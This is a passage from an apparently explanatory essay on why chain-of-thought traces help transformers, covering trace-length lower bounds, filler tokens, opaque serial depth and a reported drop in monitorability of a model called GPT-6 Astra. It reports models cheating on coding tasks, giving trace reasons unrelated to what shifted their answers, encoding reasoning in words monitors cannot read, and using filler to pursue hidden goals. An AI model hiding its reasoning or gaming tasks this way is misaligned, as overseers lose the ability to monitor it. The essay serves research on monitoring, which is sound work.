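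On the last three tasks, networks that wrote their steps did better than both other groups, and the advantage was largest in shallow networks. Networks that wrote steps could solve the tasks once their depth passed a small threshold, while those that answered directly needed far more layers or failed altogether. On the shuffles, the direct-answer networks mostly failed. Scoring was stricter for the networks that wrote steps, which had to get every step right and not just the answer.

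Addition with remainders is the one task that is not inherently serial, and in the experiments a single layer was enough to tell whether a sum was odd or even. Shallow networks in the third group also did well at moderate lengths with remainders after division by 7. Written steps still improved accuracy considerably, especially on long inputs, so an improvement from writing steps does not prove that a task requires them.

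*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work that suggests why written steps help. Whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s depends on every bit, since flipping any one changes the answer. Some weights can compute such a function in one pass, but even slight changes to them ruin the result, so training rarely finds them for long strings. If the model writes a running answer ("odd, odd, even"), each step depends on only one new bit and the previous word.

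### How few steps are too few

Amiri and colleagues prove that under hard attention, where each head looks at a single position, this odd-or-even problem needs a trace at least proportional to the input. Their proof works by fixing some of the input bits in advance:

1. They choose the fixed bits so that they distract the attention heads. Each internal result then depends on at most some constant number of the remaining bits.
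2. Each written token therefore also depends on only a constant number of them, and fixing those bits fixes the token.
3. If the trace is much shorter than the input, they can fix every token in it, and the answer too, while many input bits are still free.
4. But flipping any free bit should change the answer, so the transformer must be wrong on some input.

The argument does not apply to a question such as "are all the bits 1?", because a single 0 settles the answer. One attention head can look for a 0, so no trace is necessary.

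The same method gives linear lower bounds for the middle digit of a product and for the median of a list. Long multiplication as taught in school takes about N² steps for N-digit numbers, but the paper constructs a trace of length about N log N. For automata, a hard-attention transformer needs either no trace or one at least proportional in length to the input.

In experiments on strings of up to 500 bits, Amiri and colleagues kept only every k-th running answer in the trace. Training still succeeded for k up to about three, so a trace can skip some steps. For medians, skipping even every second step sometimes caused failure.

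Tomlinson and colleagues limit the flow of information instead. In their model, each new token can depend only on a fixed number of earlier tokens and a fixed number of bits summarizing the earlier text. They construct pairs of inputs that have different answers but look the same to the model at every step, so it writes the same trace for both and gets one wrong. This gives linear lower bounds on the length of the trace for deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s, for finding two numbers that, added to a third, give a multiple of a given number, and for deciding whether a path connects two points. The last bound is proportional to the number of arrows listed. It doesn't apply to the arrow puzzle, because only one arrow leaves each point and a solver never has to choose between branches.

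The two sets of assumptions give different bounds for the odd-or-even problem. In Tomlinson and colleagues' model, it needs no trace, because one bit can carry the running result. The bounds therefore depend on how attention is idealized as well as on the problem, and neither idealization exactly matches real attention. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether some other model of attention allows much shorter traces that training can still find. Both sets of bounds are also for the worst case, so most inputs might need fewer tokens.

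*Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) shows that a one-layer network with hard attention needs exactly ℓ written steps to apply a function ℓ times in a row, and exactly k to find the k-th 1 in a string. Following a path of four arrows therefore takes four written letters. Deeper networks may need fewer, since they can join arrows before writing anything.

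Tomlinson and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on their three problems. The number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input, and accuracy fell substantially when they set the token budget too low. These results fit the bounds, but the model often used far more tokens than the bounds require. Some of the drop in accuracy could come from cutting off a model that normally writes long outputs.

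### Learning the steps from examples

Huang and colleagues prove that training can find such solutions in one simple case. Their prompts contain statements such as "F = g(A)" and "M = h(F)", where g and h are operations, and the trace gives the values in turn, as in "A = 3, F = 5". To find M, the model must look for the statement with F on its right-hand side, just as it would look for the arrow that leaves F, and then apply h to 5.

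The proof covers a transformer with a single layer. Its small network first learns the operations from one-step problems, and its attention then learns from two-step problems to find the right statement. Every example supplies the correct earlier steps. The proof also simplifies the transformer by removing information about position and fixing most of the attention weights at zero.

How far the skill extends to longer problems depends on the operations. Huang and colleagues trained networks on problems with five steps. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 160 steps when the operations were rotations of six values, but held up only on moderately longer problems when they were shuffles of five objects.

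Huang and colleagues attribute this to statements that give the right value by coincidence. Of the 120 shuffles, 24 move the third object to fifth place, so the model can attend to the wrong statement and still produce the right answer. Training then does less to correct the misplaced attention, and the errors add up on longer problems, which have more wrong statements to attend to. But in these experiments a random rotation also had a one-in-six chance of giving the right value, close to the one-in-five chance for a shuffle, so coincidence may not be the whole explanation.

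Training the model on its own traces solved the problem. The network trained on five-step problems wrote traces for ten-step problems, and the researchers then trained it on those traces. They repeated this for 20 and 40 steps, after which accuracy was nearly perfect on problems of up to 160 steps. This worked because each version was reliable at twice the length it had trained on, so the traces it produced for the next round were correct.

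The one-layer network that tracks 160 shuffles almost certainly relies on its written steps, which it learned entirely by imitation, first of correct examples and then of its own traces. A load-bearing trace therefore does not require outcome reward, although learning such steps from reward alone is a different problem.

### What form the steps must take

The theorems imply that a fixed-depth transformer must write more than a logarithmic number of tokens to solve a problem outside TC0 at every input length, but they don't determine which tokens. In the arrow puzzle, a network that can do two lookups per pass could write "A, M" instead of "H, A, F, M". Either trace could also appear among any number of sentences that contribute nothing.

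The theorems also don't determine what language the trace is written in. If we change only the first and last steps of a transformer so that it writes and reads "plum" instead of "F" in its trace, the layers in between work exactly as before and the answer is the same. A reader who doesn't know the code would learn nothing from the trace, even though the model could not reach the answer without it.

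Even a trace in a known notation can be hard to follow. The Turing machine's trace is a complete and accurate record, but a single token in it, such as "write 0, move right", does not show which cell it changes. A reader has to add up all the moves from the beginning to find the cell, as the transformer does. If a trained model writes "H, A, F, M" instead of a code, the reason must be its training, because the computation would work equally well with either.

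## What filler tokens can and cannot add

A written step puts a result where the first layer can read it and adds a position at which the layers can do more work. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, provide only the extra positions. Because they are the same for every question, they carry no information about the problem, so if a model answers better after them than it does immediately, the improvement must come from something else.

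### More positions, the same layers

Suppose there are 20 dots between the arrow puzzle and the answer. At each dot, attention can read the puzzle and the earlier dots. If layer 10 computes at one dot that C leads to H, layer 11 can use that result at any later dot, perhaps to find A. But each time another position reads a result, the result moves up a layer. In a model with 60 layers, a chain of results from the puzzle to the answer can therefore have at most about 60 links, whether it passes through 20 dots or 20,000.

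A written "H" gets around this limit by bringing the result back to layer 1. A dot also enters at layer 1, but it would be the same dot if C led to K, so it doesn't carry the result. Because the dots are known in advance, a computer can process them all at once, which makes filler much faster than a written trace. For the same reason, filler adds no serial steps.

The extra positions allow more parallel work, which helps with pointer doubling. A position in the list can't attend to later arrows, but dots placed after the list can attend to all of them. Eight dots could each take one arrow and extend it to two steps, and eight more could attend to those and extend them to four, which gives C→M. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* proves a general version of this. With one blank token per prompt token for each layer, a standard transformer can simulate one in which every position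 attends to the whole text. Sixteen dots are enough to follow a path of four arrows, but each further doubling of the path length takes more layers as well as more dots.

### What the extra room is worth in theory

Theorists call filler tokens "padding" or "pause tokens". In their main proof, Merrill and Sabharwal use blank tokens to check a logical statement such as "some three numbers on this list add up to 100". With a list of 50 numbers, there are 50³, or 125,000, ways to fill the three places, and each blank token stands for one of them. One layer checks the sum at every blank token, and the next layers combine the results. Each "there is", "for all" or "for most" in a statement takes another layer. Statements built this way can express every problem in TC0, and padding can't enable a fixed-depth transformer to solve problems outside that class.

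London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, use the blank tokens to represent the gates and wires of a circuit. Each level of gates takes two transformer layers, one to copy values along the wires and the next to compute the gates' outputs.

London and Kanade also prove that blanks let transformers compute more functions, at least when each number has a fixed number of bits and each prompt length may have its own transformer. Without blanks, a circuit with at most n^k gates, for some fixed k, can simulate such a transformer on n tokens, and AC0 contains functions that need larger circuits. With polynomially many blanks, the transformers can compute everything in AC0. They could not prove a strict gain when precision grows with log n, because the known lower bounds on TC0 circuits are too weak. Padding probably helps there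 too, but that is still a conjecture.

They also showed that for any number of layers, a transformer with some larger number of layers can compute functions that the shallower one can't, even if the shallower one is given any polynomial number of pause tokens. This holds at fixed precision and needs no unproved assumption. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found that with enough padding, the type of attention and the width of the layers no longer affect what a transformer can compute, while depth and precision still do.

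Running the same layers repeatedly does add depth. Merrill and Sabharwal show that padded transformers can solve every problem in NC, the class of problems that can be solved quickly in parallel, if the number of repeats can grow as a power of log n, where n is the input length. A written trace of polynomial length probably still allows transformers to solve more.

These proofs allow the number of filler tokens to grow as any fixed power of the prompt length. Experiments use about ten to a few hundred, so the theory doesn't predict how much a particular model should gain from them.

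### From no gain to untrained gains

In 2023 Lanham and colleagues tested whether extra computation alone explains why traces help. They replaced each trace with a string of dots, ranging from no dots to the length of the longest of 100 sampled traces. The dots did not improve accuracy over answering immediately. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, got the same result with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.

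These models might have failed because transformers can't use dots, or because they hadn't been trained to. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that a transformer can learn to use them. In their main task, the model is given a list of short digit strings and must say whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and the second digits to 0 + 3 + 7 = 10, and both sums end in 0.

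Attention compares positions in pairs, which makes triples hard to check. Each filler dot can add one pair, such as 10 and 73, which gives 83. In the next layer, the same dot can find 27, a string that cancels 83. The pairs don't depend on one another, so all the dots can be processed at the same time.

A small transformer with four layers reached 100% accuracy with dots. Without them it did much worse, even after five times as many training steps, and the gap widened as the lists grew to 12 strings. Four layers might still be enough without filler, since a rough calculation that Pfau and colleagues cite suggests that such a transformer could in principle handle lists of up to 10,000 strings. They consider that figure unrealistic because training would not find such a solution. The dots may therefore have made a solution easier to learn, rather than making one possible.

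The model learned to use the dots from a mixture of sequences with dots and sequences with every pair sum written out in a fixed order. It did not learn to use them when the written examples instead resembled human reasoning, with later steps depending on earlier findings. London and Kanade had a similar problem when they trained two-layer transformers to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. No version beat chance when trained only on the final answer. They then gave each pause token its own target, such as whether the string has at least seven 1s. The models with pause tokens then succeeded on much longer strings than the ordinary model, which also had targets of its own but was guessing by the time strings reached 100 bits.

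Larger models can benefit from filler tokens without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition mathematics problems immediately. Accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when a sequence of counting numbers came before the answer.

### Reading the values at the dots

An improvement in accuracy doesn't reveal what happens at the filler positions. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied two very large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, so they could examine the numbers inside the layers. Neither model had been through reinforcement learning for written reasoning. The prompt gave five solved examples with filler, then a question, more filler and the word "Answer". There were four tasks:

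- adding a given number to a fact, as in "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?"
- adding two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon
- naming a letter in a word the model must first recall, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana
- solving a chain of equations with made-up variable names, some of them irrelevant

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
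|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Two facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% (easier version) |

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well on the first task, but scrambling the numbers or letters lowered the score by about ten points. Gains grew with the length of the filler, then levelled off and eventually shrank. Filler placed before the question did not help. The effect isn't universal among large models. Qwen 3 480B gained four points on the letter task and nothing on addition.

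Brauer and colleagues then looked for the intermediate values. They used the logit lens, which takes the numbers at an earlier layer and converts them into token probabilities the way the model's last step would. This shows which token the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, the first number was most readable at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually still readable, but the sum was missing.

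The researchers built an automatic procedure to test whether someone could recover these values without knowing them in advance. It collects the favoured tokens across all filler positions and the upper half of the layers, subtracts what is common to all questions, and passes the 50 strongest to another language model. That model's top two guesses included the intermediate values in 82–94% of correctly answered examples, depending on the task and model. With tokens from a different question, the rate fell to about 1%. Even without the second model, the values were among the top two candidates in 35–85% of cases.

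Information can be readable at a position without the model using it, so Brauer and colleagues also ran transplants. They took the keys and values stored at the dots in the run for one question and inserted them into the run for another. Keys and values are the numbers through which earlier positions influence later ones. Mozart died at 35 and Elizabeth I at 69, so if the model uses an age stored at the dots, a transplant from a question about Elizabeth should shift its answer to "Mozart plus 93" from 128 towards 162.

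Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. On the equations, it rose from 236th to 15th. The model's answer changed in 35% of these cases but matched the other question's answer in only 6%, so when the transplant changed the answer, it usually disrupted the calculation instead of replacing it.

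The location mattered too. For sums of two facts, Brauer and colleagues transplanted only the 12 of 53 positions where the first number was most readable, and this produced 93% of the full effect on the other answer's rank. Transplanting the other 41 had little effect and never produced the other answer. The dots therefore hold values from the calculation, and the answer depends on them.

### How a serial chain can gain without depth

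The largest gain was on the equations. This is surprising because they form a serial chain, and filler adds no serial steps. In one problem, the variable bec is 50, cad is 2 × bec − 21, and the question asks for 2 × cad − 29. The values are 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129, and each after the first depends on the one before.

But this chain is short. DeepSeek V3, which has about 60 layers, solved 31% of these problems without filler, and every problem has a chain of the same length. So a lack of depth probably did not cause its failures on the rest.

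With no filler, the prompt identifies the relevant variable only at the end, so the model has very few positions left to work in. At each one, it must find the right equations among irrelevant ones and do the arithmetic at the right layers. If the lookup of bec is wrong or too late at one position, the model has little chance to repair it. With 25 dots, the model can attempt the same lookup at many positions in the same layers while fetching the constants at others. Later positions can then use whichever results came out clearly. The dots don't lengthen any path through the network, but they let more of the attempts succeed.

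The measurements fit this explanation. Brauer and colleagues found that without filler, the values were at the answer position, with the early ones in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With dots, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread over many positions. When the model wrote its steps out, each value appeared just before the place where the model wrote it. Filler also reduced the share of attention that the answer position gave directly to the question, from about 16% to 3–4% at layer 40. Much of the difference went to the filler, which itself attended to the question.

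Filler could also shorten the chain. Some positions could combine the two equations into 4 × bec − 71 while others looked up bec, just as pointer doubling joins arrows before following them. That would skip the middle variable's value, 79. But middle variables were the easiest to recover, with their values among the top two candidates in 82% of correct cases, so DeepSeek V3 seems mostly to have followed the equations in order.

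### Filler that cannot see the question

Some gains do not come from work on the problem. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on multiplying four-digit numbers and on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations. They studied one of the models more closely on a third task, counting variables in code. They compared 17 kinds of filler, including Fibonacci numbers, animal names and random tokens.

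They report gains of up to 13 percentage points. In the main comparison, which used counting numbers as filler, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 11 points on arithmetic and 10 on multiplication, while Gemini 3 Flash gained 11 and 1. Several models gained nothing on one or both tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 appears to have gained 30 points on arithmetic, but that figure is unreliable. The model often wrote out reasoning despite instructions not to, and the researchers discarded those outputs, which probably left the easier problems.

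The effect of filler depended on its kind and on the rest of the prompt. For Qwen3-235B, random numbers and the digits of pi reduced accuracy on multiplication when the prompt contained no solved examples, but were among the most helpful fillers when it contained ten. Qwen3.5-397B fell from 91% to almost zero when the filler was a list of animals, because it stopped using the short answer format and produced long outputs. Filler can thus affect what kind of response a model gives, as any change to a prompt can. A simple version of this explanation doesn't work for Opus 4.5, which gained 9 points on multiplication from a repeated word, whether or not the instructions mentioned filler, but less than 2 if the filler came before the question.

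In the most telling control, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from reading anything earlier in the prompt, including the question, so those positions could not compute anything about the two numbers being multiplied. On multiplication without solved examples, Qwen3-235B was right 57.3% of the time without filler, 60.9% with counting numbers as filler, and 60.7% with blocked filler. In another set of runs with a lower baseline, accuracy rose from 42% to 47% with ordinary filler and to 49% with blocked filler.

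So in this case, all or nearly all of the gain came from something other than work on the problem at the filler positions. The researchers suggest that the filler may change how attention is distributed or that shifting the answer's position may matter. The gain was small, and the control covers only one model and one task, so this result doesn't overturn Brauer and colleagues' findings, since their transplants moved values specific to a question. But the transplants don't show how much of the rise from 31% to 61% those values explain. Blocking the filler from the question on the same equations would be a good way to find out.

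Baherwani and colleagues also found that filler can help a model pursue a simple hidden goal alongside its stated task.

### Why training did not strengthen the effect

If a model can do useful computation over filler tokens, training should be able to teach it to do so. Baherwani and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-235B using imitation and outcome reward. In the imitation training, they used filler sequences and answers generated by Opus 4.5, and accuracy improved equally with and without filler. In the outcome-reward training, they let the model choose its own filler and rewarded correct answers. They applied the update only to the answer tokens, but it could still affect the filler indirectly because the same weights produce both.

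The model soon used some kinds of filler much more than others. On multiplication, it settled on the words of the radio alphabet, colours and fruits within about 30 steps. It also got much better at multiplying, but it did not depend on filler to do so. After training, it answered 73.6% of 10,000 test problems correctly with random numbers as filler and 73.2% with no filler, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

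It makes sense that imitation failed. A model that copies "H, A, F, M" learns which letter follows which, but a model that copies a row of dots learns only to write dots, because the dots don't record the work that made them useful to Opus 4.5. Pfau and colleagues and London and Kanade succeeded when they supplied the missing results as training targets. Training on outcome reward doesn't require such targets in principle, but here it could raise accuracy by improving the immediate answer, without teaching the model to use the filler. Longer training or harder problems might produce a different result.

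Reward training greatly changed the mix of filler in the trace, even though the filler gave no measurable advantage after training. A large change in a trace's wording is therefore not good evidence that the new words help the model.

### Dots in place of words

Because dots can help, some of the gain from an ordinary trace over an immediate answer could come from the extra positions rather than the words. Replacing the trace with a string of dots of the same length, as Lanham and colleagues did, is a way to estimate how much the words add. On current evidence, they add a lot. Baherwani and colleagues note that filler produces small gains compared with a written trace on the same problems.

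Comparing a reasoning trace with filler dots can overestimate or underestimate how much the content of the words helps. A model has trained on far more sentences than long rows of dots, so it may do useful parallel work at the positions of ordinary words that it can't do at dots. The comparison would then wrongly attribute the benefit of that work to the words' content. The dots may also help by changing the format of the response, which would make the content seem less useful than it is.

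*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a version of this replacement to test faithfulness, replacing the whole trace with a single "..." and counting the trace as faithful if the answer changes. A single "..." leaves less room for hidden computation than a longer run of dots would. However, the test detects whether the trace is load-bearing, which is different from whether it is faithful. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the model ignored the trace when it was present, since the model might have reached the same answer another way once the trace was removed.

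Deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning removes both its words and its token positions, while replacing it with dots removes only the words. Suppose a model begins its solution to the arrow puzzle with "Let me trace the path carefully" and does worse when we delete that sentence. If putting six dots in its place restores the accuracy, the model needed the positions and not the words. Outcome reward could then favour such a phrase for its length, regardless of its meaning.

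If a path is too long for a model to trace in one forward pass, filler dots can't replace written steps such as "H, A, F, M". A code could replace them, but its tokens would have to vary with the puzzle, and fixed filler is the same for every puzzle.

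## How much serial computation fits between two written tokens

Filler tokens let a model compute at more positions but don't add layers. How much serial computation it can do without writing therefore depends on the longest chain of steps between one readable output and the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind call the length of this chain opaque serial depth. If this depth is low, long serial reasoning has to pass through readable text.

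### Counting levels

The number of layers is a rough measure of this length, but it isn't clear what counts as a layer. Normalization, for example, could be a layer of its own or part of another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead count the levels of a circuit whose wires carry numbers rather than bits. Each gate either combines two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function such as an exponential to one number. They define a network's depth as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and has a size at most polynomial in the number of weights. Without the limit on size, some very deep networks would count as shallow because a giant lookup table could compute the same function.

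The next step is to mark the outputs a person could read, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens. Each token the model writes is a function of the tokens before it, and the opaque serial depth is the greatest depth among these functions. For a standard transformer, this is the depth of one forward pass over the longest text the model accepts, no matter how long its trace is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

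- Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero. This takes 2 levels.
- Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies four values by weights (1 level), adds the four products (2 levels) and replaces a negative result with zero (1 level). This takes 4 levels.
- The output multiplies four values by weights (1 level) and adds the products (2 levels). This takes 3 levels.

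The total is 9 levels. Adding four numbers takes only two levels because two additions can happen at once and a third combines their results. Widening a layer therefore adds few levels. With 1,024 units in each hidden layer, each sum would take ten levels instead of two, and the total would be 25. If the 2,040 extra units instead formed 510 more layers of four, the total would be 2,049.

The TC0 limit is based on circuits with threshold gates, which can add numbers from across the whole prompt in a constant number of levels. With two-input gates, adding T numbers takes about log₂ T levels, so by this measure the depth of a forward pass grows slowly with the length of the text.

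### Bounds for Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of Google models with public weights. In the table, T is the number of tokens.

| Model | Upper bound on depth | At full context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

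The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length has little effect on depth, partly because most Gemma layers attend only to nearby tokens. Doubling the text length adds just 8 levels to the smallest model's depth.

These figures are upper bounds because each comes from one particular circuit, and a shallower one may exist. Finding the shallowest is generally intractable. Estimates for Gemma 3 1B vary with the method used, though the model's capabilities stay the same. The same researchers get 5,728 with an automatic calculator and 4,490 by hand. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gets 1,954 by allowing more powerful gates and packing two numbers onto each wire.

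The bounds are also a poor measure of skill because they depend only on the architecture. A Gemma model with random weights can't do anything useful, but it has the same bound as the trained one. Most of the levels add up long rows of numbers. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so its 4,490 levels average about 170 per layer, but each layer can do only one round of lookups in the arrow puzzle.

A model with a depth bound of 4,490 can't complete a computation in one pass if every reasonably sized circuit for that computation needs 5,000 levels. But few practical tasks have a proven minimum depth, so the bounds are mainly useful for comparing designs.

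### The paths that each design adds

We can picture a model's computation as a grid, with tokens running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. An opaque path is a route through this grid that doesn't pass through a readable token.

In a standard transformer, a path of computation can move right only by also moving up a layer, so with L layers it has at most L steps before the model outputs a token. At each step the model adds up numbers within a position, which takes about log D levels of addition if each position holds D numbers, and across the text, which takes about log T levels if the text has T tokens. The total depth therefore grows as L(log T + log D).

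In a recurrent network, each recurrent layer computes its state at one token from its own state at the previous token, so a path can also move right without moving up. A single such layer can track the five cups through any number of instructions by updating the arrangement at each one, without writing anything. A path can take T steps right and L steps up, so depth grows as (L + T) log D. T and L add rather than multiply because a path never moves down, so it can't cross the grid more than once.

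Some models feed their hidden states back in as input, a design known as latent reasoning. In COCONUT, a method from Meta, the top layer's hidden state becomes the first layer's input at the next position, with no token in between. This adds a path from the top of the grid to the bottom. In the arrow puzzle, a model could find H in one pass, carry it to the next as a hidden state, and go on to A. With K hidden steps, each a full pass, depth grows as K·L(log T + log D).

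A looped transformer also returns to the bottom of the grid, but before writing the next token. It runs the same layers k times, which multiplies the depth by k. Raschka describes two small examples. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44, and ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Steps with 60 layers and 1,000 positions |
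|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L(log T + log D) | 60 |
| Transformer looped twice | 2L(log T + log D) | 120 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | 1,060 |
| Hidden states fed back at every position | K·L(log T + log D) | 60,000 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider a model with a memory that keeps hidden states from one query to the next. Its depth has no bound in terms of L, T and D, because each stored item can build on earlier ones indefinitely. Text diffusion models, which repeatedly revise a whole passage, add no depth if every draft consists of readable tokens.

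The way a model runs in practice can make it look deeper than it is. Mamba, a recurrent model, usually processes tokens one at a time, but an equivalent parallel calculation needs only a logarithmic number of extra levels. Because depth is defined by the shallowest circuit, Redwood Research counts Mamba as only moderately deeper than a transformer.

### Which outputs count as readable

All these figures depend on which outputs count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from those outputs alone, or considering what training optimized them for. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, set out a more specific but fairly permissive rule for Redwood Research, which developers can apply before they train a model. Outputs count as readable if they meet three conditions:

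- The model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- They consist only of tokens whose meanings come from that training, apart from a few markers with fixed meanings.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its hidden states.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change whether an output counts. For a standard transformer with L layers, d numbers per position and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximate formula

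depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, 1,152 numbers per position and a limit of 32,768 tokens. The formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the 1,954 from the detailed calculation.

By this measure, no open-source model that writes a trace has a depth above about 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Redwood Research estimates that if current trends continue, depth will grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Latent reasoning would increase depth far more. A model as shallow as Gemma 3 1B would reach nearly two million if it fed its hidden states back for 1,000 steps.

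Smaller differences are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is unusually deep because each of its 61 layers includes two long normalization procedures that add about 100 levels each. These procedures handle only 16 numbers at a time and have no learned weights, so they can't do any significant reasoning. Redwood Research regards this as a flaw in the measure.

A more serious weakness is that garbled text still counts as readable. Suppose reinforcement learning leads a model to write "plum" where it used to write F. The trace still counts as readable, because "plum" is an ordinary token that the model learned in pretraining. If the developers had instead added a new, meaningless token to replace F, the trace would count as opaque, and 1,000 such tokens would multiply the depth by 1,000. The computation could be the same in both cases, and a reader couldn't understand either trace.

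Redwood Research accepts this weakness because nobody can know before training whether a trace will stay legible. It also worries that a legibility requirement would encourage developers to train traces to look like clean English, which could make them less faithful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' question-answering test could detect the problem with "plum", but only after training. A low score on Redwood Research's measure means that long reasoning must pass through tokens, whether or not anyone can understand them.

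### GPT-6 Astra

These distinctions became a subject of public controversy in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique in OpenAI's forthcoming GPT-6 Astra improved its performance but would make less of its thinking visible. The technique was recurrent depth, also called looping. According to Kahn, several OpenAI researchers said they had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible.

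Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused" but did not deny that Astra uses recurrent depth, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* He promised more detail on the architecture later. The only figure he gave was that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That rules out latent reasoning over hundreds of steps but would allow a substantial increase over Astra's immediate predecessors. Sheffield and colleagues think those models may have been no deeper than GPT-4, and perhaps somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were.

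The benefit of doubling a model's depth depends on the task. If the task has no shortcut, twice the depth allows at most about twice as many serial steps. With pointer doubling, twice the depth could in theory allow twice as many rounds, which would square the length of the path the model can follow.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms a "substantial decrease" in Astra's monitorability, which is how well a monitor can tell from the trace what the model did. The monitor in OpenAI's tests was another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests, OpenAI added a hint to the prompt and asked the monitor whether the hint had influenced Astra's answer. In others, it asked the monitor which steps Astra had taken to solve a problem, or whether Astra had cheated on a coding task.

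Monitors that saw only the trace did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths. Most of the overall gap came from Astra's shorter traces, which often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. Some were empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when both models wrote long traces, but it persisted in two sets of tests, where a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers but Astra gave other reasons for them in the trace. Monitors that saw only actions and final outputs did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol.

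Astra could also do much more without a reasoning trace, including when it had to give a numerical answer immediately, with no room to reason in the output. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggested that the length of the tasks it could complete this way, measured by how long they take people, may have grown about tenfold.

### Depth or greater capability

Sheffield and colleagues consider it unclear why monitorability fell, but think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. If more serial steps fit into one pass, the model has less need to write them down.

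Others attribute the fall to greater capability. Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, said it was a by-product of more intelligent models, not of changes in architecture, according to Gizmodo. Pachocki also expected monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Raschka argues that a better model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so its traces are shorter. He notes that the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and that few people think using fewer tokens makes Sol much harder to interpret.

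The system card doesn't settle why Astra needs to write less. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain a different change, Astra's greater ability to control what it writes in its trace when told to. That is not direct evidence about why Astra needs to write less, but OpenAI did find that this control was correlated with the ability to work without a trace.

Later research at OpenAI supports both explanations. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that models are better at reasoning without a written trace if their base model predicts text more accurately, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. A post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, reaches the same two conclusions. Greater capability would therefore have reduced Astra's need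 to write out its reasoning even without looping, and looping may have reduced it further.

The two causes are also hard to separate because looping makes models more capable. Raschka cites a study in which looped models needed about 7–18% less training compute than ordinary ones to predict text equally well. This gain is modest, but average accuracy at predicting text may understate the effect on serial tasks. In another study he describes, reusing layers improved multi-step mathematics but barely changed how much knowledge the model stored. A fairer test would compare looped and ordinary models that predict text equally well and see which can do more without a written reasoning trace. OpenAI could run this test, but outsiders know too little about Astra's design.

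### Whether hard problems still force a model to write

The argument that hard problems force a standard transformer to write out intermediate steps depends on the model's fixed depth. Looping the layers a fixed number of times only raises how hard a problem must be before the model has to write. A model that runs its layers twice may follow a longer path of arrows before it writes a letter, but some problems will still be too long for it.

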